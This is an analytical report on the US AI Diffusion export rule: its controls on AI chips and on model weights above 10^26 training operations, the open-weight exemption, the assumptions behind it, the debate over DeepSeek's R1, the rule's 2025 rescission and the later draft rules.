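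A French company that trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips could still sell copies to a German company under the license exception. To sell one to a Brazilian company, it needed a license, which Washington would presumably refuse. The control still applied if the model was later adapted or compressed, on any hardware.

BIS applied the control to weights produced abroad because, it said, stolen weights are equally dangerous wherever the model was trained. It also argued that nobody could perform 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. The rule therefore reached nearly every foreign developer that might have mattered. This was a large claim to jurisdiction, because the only American contribution to a model could be the technology used to make the chips.

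### Open-weight models and the moving threshold

4E091 did not cover model weights published for anyone to download, because the EAR generally do not cover published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also defended the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built some of the leading translation tools on them. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for risks. BIS concluded that, for now, these benefits outweighed the dangers.

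The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about the terrorist group, because a developer that could not send its weights to one Polish bank could still publish them for anyone to download, including China and the terrorist group. BIS's position was reasonable only while open models were well behind closed ones. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks.

The rule also protected people who adapt open models, since their additional training could have pushed a model over the threshold. A model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded an allowance. BIS set this at 2 × 10^25 operations in its introduction to the rule and 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulation, or in either case 25 percent if that was higher. The discrepancy would have made little difference at first, because the allowance mattered only if the original model had already used about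 7.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

The strongest open model could also raise the threshold for closed ones. The steps were:

1. Identify the most capable published model, using a combination of common benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods.
3. If the result is above 10^26, exempt closed models trained with fewer operations than that.

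The estimate could not fall as methods improved, so an exempt model would not come back under the control. Developers could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a government testing body) and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to classify a model.

BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. That reasoning is hard to dispute, but the regulation compared training operations rather than abilities. BIS itself had observed that closed developers get more out of the same computing power through methods they keep secret. If the best open model were estimated to have used 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and better methods could be stronger than any open model and still be exempt.

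How quickly the threshold would have risen depends on how closely open models follow closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, one of the dangers BIS had named. If the gap is similar for general capabilities, the license requirement would have protected a typical closed model for about half a year before an open one caught up.

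### How many models exceeded 10^26 operations

When BIS published the rule, no released model was known to have crossed the threshold. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), both from that spring, project how quickly others would follow.

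| Date | Models above 10^26 operations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | None known | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2025 | 2 | Epoch AI, estimates for individual models |
| By 2026 | About 10 | Epoch AI, projection |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 (plausible extremes 10 and 80) | Epoch AI, projection |
| End of 2028 | 81 (95th percentile 148) | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projection |
| Start of 2030 | Over 200 | Epoch AI, projection |

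The mid-2025 count of two models is uncertain. Epoch AI was fairly confident in its estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 operations. It called its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, speculative and said the real number could be as low as 5 × 10^25. It gave no figure for several leading models from OpenAI and Google, so the true count was probably higher.

The projections extend past trends in spending and the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 23 models exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but this match is little evidence that the projections for 2028 are accurate. The estimate of 10 to 30 models during 2026 is more useful because it extrapolates over fewer years.

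Exporters would have had to deal with more sets of weights than the table shows. Epoch AI counts a model and the variants built on it as one, but under 4E091 each variant was a separate set of weights that might need a license. Epoch AI's count also leaves out models that developers never announce and small models that would exceed the threshold only because of BIS's distillation rule.

BIS had written that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology, which was true in January 2025. If the threshold had stayed at 10^26, the control would have covered dozens of models within about two years, many of them no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use such thresholds must either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. The rule's link to open models would have raised it, but only if the Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or BIS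 itself, had kept the estimates up to date.

### Training operations as a measure of ability

BIS called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It wrote that researchers disagreed about whether to use computing power for more weights or more data, but generally agreed that more computing power produces a better model if the architecture stays the same. That condition seriously limits the proxy, because architectures and training methods differ between companies and improve every year.

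*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes computing thresholds in general because better data, better training techniques and new architectures can all make a model more capable without more operations. It also says there is no settled way to count operations for different kinds of system, a problem that BIS's detailed counting rules partly addressed. The paper recommends using such thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that need closer evaluation. BIS instead required a license based on the threshold alone, without evaluating individual models.

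Epoch AI has some evidence on how closely benchmark scores still tracked training operations in 2025. When it used only benchmark scores to estimate the training operations of models for which the number was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Benchmark scores can therefore distinguish a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, but they can't reliably show whether a model is slightly below or slightly above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and if that estimate is too low by the average factor, the model is above the threshold.

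Epoch AI did not try the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models use much more computing power when they run, so their scores may relate differently to training. BIS did not count that computing power, but it did count later training. It would probably also have counted the answers a model generates for itself in reinforcement learning, because the rules on data from other models seem broad enough to cover them.

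Counting training operations let developers predict whether they would need a license, because they set that number before training starts. Benchmarks can only test a model after it has been trained, and a company could train a model to score badly on them.

BIS argued that a threshold below 10^26 operations could not work. Companies already stored the weights of weaker models all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. BIS admitted that these weaker models had "shown concerning capabilities". It said government experts agreed that the next generation would make dangerous activities significantly easier, but it gave no test results to show why the danger would increase at that point. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and Epoch AI had found 33 models above it by mid-2025. The EU could choose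 a lower threshold because its law regulates models that are already on the market, whereas an export license is useful only for weights that have not yet spread.

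## What the January 2025 rule assumed about frontier AI

Rationing chips and licensing model weights makes sense only if the most advanced AI models are unusually dangerous or valuable, and if the United States can still decide who gets them. Biden administration officials stated some of these beliefs openly, but others show only in the rule's design. BIS never mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, when it explained the rule, so any role AGI played can only be inferred.

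### The reasons officials gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in the rule's explanatory preamble. Citing a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it warned that AI models could serve foreign militaries and intelligence services, help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and make mass surveillance easier. Its most concrete example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give an amateur protocols and help with failed attempts.

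These were mostly forecasts. BIS expected the dangers to grow as models improved and did not cite a case in which a model had already helped someone build a weapon. In its fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House claimed that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, in these harmful ways, but it gave no examples.

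BIS also wrote that if the largest clusters and the best weights spread in stages, the government would have time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before that generation became widespread. This is probably the best argument in the preamble, because it doesn't depend on keeping anything secret forever.

BIS wanted to allow some AI abroad. It expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American companies would miss, and it expected American developers to need computing clusters and copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers. But it saw some risk of theft in every export, even to an approved buyer in an allied country.

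Much of this follows a policy President Biden set in October 2024 in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which BIS quotes. The memorandum's "fundamental premise" was that advances at the frontier would matter greatly for national security and foreign policy "in the near future", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024) called rapid growth in computing power for frontier models one of the most pressing needs.

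The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reads the memorandum as also supplying a larger justification for the older controls, one that officials had mostly not stated in public. In *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, CSIS recalls that some allies thought the military reasons officials gave in 2022 were too incomplete to explain the reversal of 25 years of trade policy toward China.

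Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan stressed different things when they announced the Diffusion Rule. Raimondo mostly described how narrow it was. She told reporters that "the focus is on the frontier" (Stoddart, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, 2025), which she said meant the largest clusters and the most advanced models (Nextgov, *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products*, 2025). CIO Dive reported that she wanted ordinary commercial business in AI to continue "uninterrupted by this rule". Export Compliance Daily reported that she conceded "no rule is perfect", and that industry groups had called the rule "underinformed".

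Sullivan talked more about where companies would train models. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), he promised that "frontier AI training infrastructure" would stay in the United States and closely allied countries. He also told reporters that the country should be ready for AI to improve rapidly, according to NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech*. Together, the two officials described a rule about a small number of models that they expected to improve quickly.

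An earlier draft was blunter about who would be left out. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* quotes a version dated December 10, 2024, which aimed to give "only a select group of foreign entities and destinations" access to the best American model weights or the largest clusters. In the published rule, BIS instead described strict security conditions for weights and the building of large clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion. The drafters may have softened the language more than the policy, since most of the world still faced quotas.

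### Ben Buchanan on AGI

Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, talked about AGI directly once he had left office. The Ezra Klein Show published its interview with him on March 4, 2025, as *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). The show's description defines AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. In that description, Klein wrote that people in AI laboratories and former White House officials had told him to expect AGI during President Trump's term, and that Buchanan was one of those who had contacted him.

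Buchanan thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. In an excerpt posted as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he described the administration's work as "building a foundation for something that was coming". He said it would not arrive during their time in office and that the next team would have to deal with it.

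Buchanan's remarks are good evidence that a senior adviser expected very powerful AI soon and saw the administration's policy as preparation for it. They are weaker evidence about the Diffusion Rule, because he was speaking about AI policy in general, two months after the rule came out. Officials at the Commerce Department may also have had other reasons for supporting the rule.

His forecast is also disputed. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agrees that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes but thinks Klein was far too certain that it was imminent.

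### More computing power, better models

BIS said that a model's abilities grow with the computing power used to train it, and it based the rule on that belief, measuring chips in TPP and models in training operations. It relied on published research and did no tests of its own. It also noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year and planned clusters "many times larger" by the end of the decade.

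BIS never published its forecast for those clusters, but the ceilings for national validated end users reveal it. BIS meant them to stay about a year behind the frontier, so moving each one back a year gives its estimate of the cluster a leading developer would need:

| Date | Cluster needed at the frontier (H100s) | Ceiling a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 40,000 | Early 2025 |
| Early 2025 | 120,000 | Early 2026 |
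| Early 2026 | 320,000 | Early 2027 |

BIS therefore expected frontier clusters to grow about threefold a year. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper (Harithas 2025), cites an Epoch AI estimate that the number of operations used in training grows faster, at four to five times a year. The two rates are compatible if developers also run their clusters for longer.

BIS's estimate for early 2025 looks about right. In 100 days at a third of their peak speed, 120,000 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released that February, is 4.6 × 10^26. So BIS understood the trend well. Within days of the rule, DeepSeek's work raised the separate question of whether the trend was the right thing to regulate.

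### The importance of the next few years

Officials came close to saying that the next few years would matter most. Sullivan spoke of a rapid rise and the White House referred to the "near future", but in these statements no official said that a contest with China would be decided by a certain date.

The quotas ran only to the end of 2027, which could reflect a belief that the crucial period would be over by then. BIS gave a more practical reason in its published answers about the rule. It wanted to give industry a predictable three-year roadmap, and it could not set later quotas while security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing. An agency forecasting something that triples every year would have good reason to stop after three years, whatever it thought about AGI.

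The flat ceiling for 2027 also suggests that BIS had not planned that year very carefully. It left the ceiling at 320,000 H100s for all four quarters, although its forecast implied continued growth. By the last quarter, approved companies would have been 21 months behind BIS's estimate of the frontier instead of 12. BIS probably expected to set new numbers, since it had promised to review the quotas every year. Someone convinced that 2027 would be decisive might have wanted the longer lag, but BIS gave no such reason.

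The idea of an AI race decided within a few years was common in Washington. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says national security circles see a sprint toward AGI that one country will win. The paper calls this the wrong race and proposes a "marathon" in which countries compete to put AI to use. The Diffusion Rule partly reflects both views, since BIS slowed the spread of the largest clusters but did not restrict access to finished models over a network.

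### Danger in a few frontier models

BIS stated this assumption as plainly as the one about computing power, writing that its controls would address "only the starkest risks" at the frontier. The exception for orders of up to about 1,700 H100s and the threshold of 10^26 operations for model weights both follow directly from it.

BIS described the dangers in terms of what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, but it set its limits relative to the best models of the day. A model that can help make a pathogen is just as dangerous a year later, when it is no longer at the frontier. BIS's limits could delay the spread of such a model while the government prepared defenses, but they could not prevent it.

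BIS's biological example also fits the limits poorly because a specialized model trained on biological sequences usually needs far fewer operations than a frontier chatbot. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on such data, a thousand times lower than the general one. BIS did not include the lower threshold in the export rule, so a developer could have sent a dangerous specialized model abroad without a license under 4E091.

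### Third countries

BIS said openly that adversaries could get chips and weights through other countries. Of the rule's assumptions, this one had the most evidence behind it. As in 2023, the agency pointed to public reports of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries. Harithas cites a press report that smuggling Nvidia chips to China had become an industry. The worldwide license requirement follows from this concern.

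For weights the concern rested on logic more than on cases, since BIS did not cite an actual theft.

### Partners without alternatives

The rule appears to have assumed that other countries would accept American conditions because they had nowhere else to buy. No official said this in these documents; BIS wrote that buyers "willing to abide by" security measures would receive access. But a national validated end user had to accept conditions that included regular inspections and giving up advanced Chinese networking equipment. A government would be unlikely to let its companies agree to that if it could get similar chips elsewhere on easier terms.

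In early 2025 there was good evidence for the assumption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that most of the world's AI computing capacity was already in the United States and that American companies dominated the cloud market, so it thought parts of the rule were less dramatic than they looked. But *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I* (2025), in The New York Times, reported that governments, particularly in the Middle East, were spending heavily to attract enormous data centers. Rich buyers have the most reason to look for another supplier, and BIS did not estimate in the preamble how many chips Chinese companies could offer them.

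Lennart Heim, who studies AI at the research organization RAND, published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) the day after the announcement. Heim asks in the subtitle whether export controls can create "a U.S.-led global artificial intelligence ecosystem". Doing so is harder than denying chips to China, because an ecosystem needs members who want to join. The White House expressed the same ambition when it wrote that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

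### Smuggling and bargaining as the real purpose

Concern about smuggling could explain much of the rule, without any view about AGI or even frontier models. The White House said the rule built on earlier controls by "thwarting smuggling" and "closing other loopholes". On this reading, BIS needed a worldwide license requirement simply because smugglers could move to any country that lacked one.

The quotas look like an opening offer. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement that covered clean energy as well as export controls and technology security. Clean energy has little to do with smuggling or dangerous models, so including it suggests that the administration saw chips as leverage on other issues. The delay before sellers had to comply also gave governments time to negotiate.

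Economic goals explain some of the rest of the rule. Sullivan and the White House both said they did not want companies to move frontier AI offshore, and the requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States would make sense as industrial policy alone.

But several provisions are hard to explain if the rule was aimed mainly at smuggling, and they show that BIS cared about who could train frontier models. An anti-smuggling rule would be strictest about small orders from unknown buyers, because a shell company can easily place them, but BIS exempted those orders. Smuggling also doesn't explain why BIS set the ceilings a year behind the frontier, or why approved companies could run any finished model in a Tier 2 country but needed permission to train the most advanced ones there.

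Supporting the rule may not have required a belief in AGI. A person who expected steady progress and worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons could have agreed with every reason in the preamble. Someone who expected AGI by 2027, and thought it would give its owner a lead large enough to dominate rivals militarily or economically, might well have found the rule too lenient, because BIS was prepared to let an unlimited number of companies in most of the world build clusters only a year behind the leaders.

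### The argument over DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1, and in DeepSeek's own tests it came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to download. The company reported a training cost for the underlying model far below what most people thought American laboratories were spending. It said it had used Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could sell to China until the October 2023 controls.

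Critics of export controls took this as proof that BIS had overrated computing power. They argued that if a company with fewer and slower chips could nearly match the leaders, chip counts were a poor guide to who could build a dangerous model. The threshold of 10^26 operations for controlling model weights also looked doubtful, because DeepSeek had come close to the frontier with far fewer. BIS had exempted open models partly because it judged them weaker than the best closed ones, and within a week R1 made that judgment harder to defend.

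Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had still needed American-designed chips. They also argued that better methods make chips more valuable, because a company that gets twice as much out of each chip has good reason to buy more, and that a company with ten times as many chips as its rivals can use the same methods and stay ahead. Reasoning models strengthen this point, since they need a lot of computing power each time they answer. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in a submission supporting the rule that American dominance in AI is "contingent on America's continued compute advantage". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from a rival's lack of chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

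BIS recognized that architecture and methods matter as well as computing power. It limited its control to the frontier because it expected "increasingly powerful models" to keep appearing abroad. R1 was therefore more consistent with the rule's assumptions than the public's surprise suggested.

R1 also could not have tested the Diffusion Rule itself, because BIS hadn't yet required anyone to comply and the rule didn't change the presumption of denial for China. If anything, R1 tested the 2022 controls, which had let NVIDIA keep selling H800s to Chinese buyers for a year. The reply that DeepSeek relied on such chips is correct, but it shows only that the controls had a gap, not how well DeepSeek would have done without those chips.

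Later events have weighed against the strong version of the objection, that computing power no longer matters much. A month after R1, xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed BIS's threshold, and Epoch AI expected others to follow quickly. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, under a president who had rejected the rule, the agency also extended its controls to rented chips, which suggests it still thought chips mattered.

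The weaker claim that limits on computing power may not keep other countries far behind for long has held up better. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, less than the year by which BIS meant to hold back approved companies in Tier 2. If the gap is similar for other dangerous capabilities, those companies could have downloaded a better model than BIS wanted them to be able to train. They would still have needed chips to run it for large numbers of users, and on that point the defenders of the controls have the stronger argument.

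Chinese developers may trail because they lack chips, because American companies keep their best methods secret, or because copying anything takes some months. One would expect a lag of half a year under all three explanations, so the size of the gap doesn't show which is right. Supporters of export controls tend to attribute it to the lack of chips, and they may be right.

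## The May 2025 withdrawal and the eighteen months that followed

The four months between the Diffusion Rule's publication in January 2025 and its May 15 compliance date gave companies and foreign governments time to lobby a new administration that had no stake in the rule.

### Objections to the rule and the case for keeping it

Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft, the European Commission and the governments of Tier 2 countries objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, allies and American AI companies feared that the rule would weaken competitiveness and undermine innovation.

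The rule threatened the companies in different ways. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everybody, so any limit on foreign buyers shrank its market. For cloud companies the effect depended on size, because the rule's percentage limits left a smaller provider such as Oracle with less room than Microsoft to build a large site in any one Tier 2 country.

Foreign governments had a different problem. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, although EU companies are supposed to be able to do business anywhere in the union on equal terms. Poland got the same quota as India, and companies in either country that wanted more would probably have depended on their government's dealings with Washington. According to Alper and Nellis of Reuters, the rule would have routed most purchases through a handful of American cloud companies. A government that wanted a domestic AI industry could reasonably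 dislike that, even if its citizens could use every American model over a network.

In January BIS had promised "secure and responsible foreign entities" access to the best American models and the clusters needed to train them. Defenders of the rule could point out that validation offered any number of companies a way around the quotas. Anthropic supported the rule and proposed adjusting it rather than dropping it.

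BIS could have answered much of the criticism by adjusting the rule, for example by moving Poland into Tier 1 or giving India a larger quota, while keeping the security conditions and the worldwide license requirement. That would not have satisfied a seller that objected to needing the US government's permission at all. The other major disagreement was over whether buyers refused American chips would turn to Chinese ones, and there was little evidence on that in the spring of 2025.

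### The May 13 announcement

The administration chose to drop the rule. Before the formal announcement, BIS had called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule", as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts. Two days before the compliance date came BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). In this press release BIS said three things about the rule's future:

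- Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it.
- BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the repeal.
- BIS would issue a replacement at some later date.

BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It did not estimate the size of any of these effects. The complaint about status was fair for a country such as Poland, whose companies had bought chips without a license before the rule. It fits Saudi Arabia less well, because Saudi buyers already needed a license for the best chips and the Diffusion Rule would have let them receive small orders without one.

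The press release exists in two versions. In a PDF dated May 12, BIS wrote that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, but a web page dated May 13 used "announced" instead. Akin Gump's legal alert, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), used "initiated" on May 13 and noted on May 16 that BIS had updated the release. The wording probably changed in that update.

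"Initiated" is more accurate than "announced a rescission," which is easier to misread as a finished repeal. An agency repeals a regulation by publishing another regulation, and BIS had not done that. Many readers had concluded anyway that the rule was repealed. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* is typical of the headlines.

BIS also softened its language about Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend processors are the best-known alternative to Nvidia's. In the first version it announced guidance that using Ascend chips violated American export controls, but in the later one it wrote of "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

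### Guidance on Huawei's chips

The Huawei document was one of three that BIS published on May 13. All three explained how BIS interpreted existing regulations, without changing them, and the interpretation in the Huawei document was very broad.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on a provision that forbids people to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item when they know that somebody has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. BIS's reasoning runs as follows:

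1. A chip that exceeds the threshold in code 3A090 and was designed by a Chinese company was almost certainly designed with American software or made with equipment based on American technology. It is therefore likely to be subject to the EAR.
2. The designer needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to deliver the finished chips.
3. BIS thinks it likely that these companies did not have the licenses, so the chip was probably made in violation of the rules.
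4. Anyone who uses the chip and knows this is breaking the rules too.

BIS applied this presumption by name to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and said the list was not complete. Any company in the world that wanted to use such a chip was supposed to confirm with its supplier that both licenses existed. BIS made an allowance only for people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

The guidance is clever because General Prohibition 10 depends on what a party knows. Before May 13, a data center operator in Malaysia could plausibly claim to know nothing about how Huawei's chips were made, but that became much harder once BIS published its view. Crowell & Moring tells clients in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounts to a prohibition and that no license exception for advanced chips gets around it.

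The guidance would be hard to enforce, though. Huawei's customers inside China had little reason to care, and outside China BIS would have to be willing to punish a foreign telephone company or ministry for buying Chinese equipment. The guidance could still deter a company that also wanted Nvidia chips, since BIS listed loss of export privileges among the penalties. BIS was removing limits on how many American chips foreigners could buy while also making it legally risky to buy Chinese ones.

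### Guidance on training Chinese models

Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in other countries, and the second document dealt with part of that trade. In a policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025) warned of three situations that might require a license:

- A seller ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.
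- A cloud provider that already has the chips turns them over to such training.
- An American citizen or company provides support for it.

In each case the requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* explains that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask. A cloud provider in Singapore could still rent chips to a Chinese company training a shopping assistant, as long as the provider had no reason to suspect a military purpose.

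BIS's press release inaccurately described the policy statement as covering both "training and inference" of Chinese models. The statement covers only training, so it did not apply to a Chinese company that just wanted to run its finished model on rented chips.

BIS did reserve a stronger penalty for foreign companies training models that could support these military uses. It said it could put them on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods, even if they had not violated any regulation. A listing would threaten the survival of a cloud provider that depends on Nvidia.

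### Warning signs of smuggling

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new warning signs for sellers. Several are signs of an obvious shell company, such as a customer with almost no presence online or a large order going to someone's home. Others apply when a data center operator can't confirm that it has the power and cooling to run the chips, or when a cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

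The first two signs are much less useful to a seller because they apply to most honest customers. One is that the customer had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began. The other is that it had received some by then and has bought many more since. Together they cover almost everyone who joined the AI boom, including any start-up founded after October 2022. BIS still had good reason to be suspicious of new buyers.

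BIS also recommended seven checks, including looking up when a customer was incorporated, finding its ultimate owner and getting written confirmation from the data center. It advised extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could run more than 6,000 H100s after allowing for cooling.

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have collected much of this information itself through licenses, certificates and twice-yearly reports. After May 13 it relied on sellers to gather it, and sellers lose money when they find a problem.

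### The rule on paper and the rule in practice

For the next eighteen months, the published regulations differed from the rules that companies followed. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, advised that the announcement appeared to put exporters back where they had been before the Diffusion Rule. The 2023 license requirements still applied, and Kirkland & Ellis noted that the accompanying review policies did too. In Baker McKenzie's view, the control on model weights had "effectively been removed".

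The text of the regulations still required a license to ship an H100 to Warsaw. A seller who shipped one without a license was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce that requirement, and BIS could withdraw that promise. Because the promise was public, prosecution was very unlikely.

It was unclear whether the rule's new license exceptions still applied. On paper, a Saudi university could still receive a small order without the license that the older rules required. Baker McKenzie read the announcement as suspending the new exceptions along with the new requirements, so a cautious seller would have applied for a license. But BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule, and that instruction did not clearly withdraw the permissions the rule granted.

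Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the Commerce Department had followed the proper procedure. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote it down. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

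GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued a year after the announcement, accepted the first half of that reply, agreeing that the planned repeal was not final and there was nothing yet to review. But GAO concluded that the order not to enforce was final, and was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. GAO contrasted it with a case in which the Education Department had temporarily waived penalties for student borrowers who missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and the interest, whereas Commerce had suspended the requirements themselves, for everyone and with no end date. GAO also cited the department's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal instruction.

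GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and the decision made little practical difference to exporters. They most needed to know what would be in the replacement rule. A company planning a data center abroad might receive chips over several years, but Kirkland & Ellis could not tell its clients whether the new rule would add license requirements or when it would arrive. Some speculated that countries would negotiate access one by one, and Engadget reported that the new policy might become part of tariff talks.

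### The July 2025 draft on Malaysia and Thailand

The first reported draft was narrow, targeting Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department wanted to restrict AI chip shipments to both countries because it suspected that intermediaries there were passing chips to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reported that officials planned to publish the restrictions together with the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule. The repeal would end the global controls but keep those on China and more than 40 other countries, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*.

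People familiar with the draft called it far from a comprehensive replacement for the Diffusion Rule. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), it did not settle what security American chips needed in foreign data centers, a question of particular importance in the Middle East. The Diffusion Rule had covered those requirements in great detail.

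BIS did not issue the draft that summer. It eventually required licenses for Malaysia in November 2026, sixteen months later.

### The draft that Commerce withdrew in March 2026

The second draft was far more ambitious. On February 26, 2026, a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on a government website as pending review by other agencies. A week later Alper and Nellis described a document containing its terms, which rose with the size of the purchase:

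| Number of chips | Terms under consideration |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A license might be needed, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Foreign investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

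Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on a draft rule that would require American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 allies, the draft did not start from the premise that close allies should be exempt, so a buyer in Japan might have needed a license for a few hundred chips. The administration had attacked its predecessor for downgrading dozens of countries, but its officials were now considering a license requirement for nearly all countries.

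In other respects the draft was looser. It had no control on model weights, and the reported terms did not include fixed national quotas. It might also have allowed much more computing power, depending on how officials counted chips. Alper and Nellis gave the thresholds in chips without naming a chip model. If an Nvidia B300 counted as one chip, 200,000 of them would have a total TPP of 10.8 billion, about the same as 680,000 H100s.

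The condition on investment is the clearest sign of a change in purpose, because money spent on a data center in Texas does nothing to stop chips in another country from reaching China. Saif Khan, a former Biden national security official, told Reuters that the rule could help against diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the license requirements were too broad and suggested that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The Commerce Department's reply did little to counter that suggestion. The department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach it had used with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. It also said it would not return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework.

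On March 13, about two weeks after the review began, the department withdrew the draft. Freifeld, also of Reuters, quoted an official as saying it "was always a draft" and that earlier discussions had been preliminary. A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to reconcile AI dominance with national security. That is one person's guess, but it is consistent with the department's having promised a simpler rule for a year and then considered one that would have reached more buyers than Biden's.

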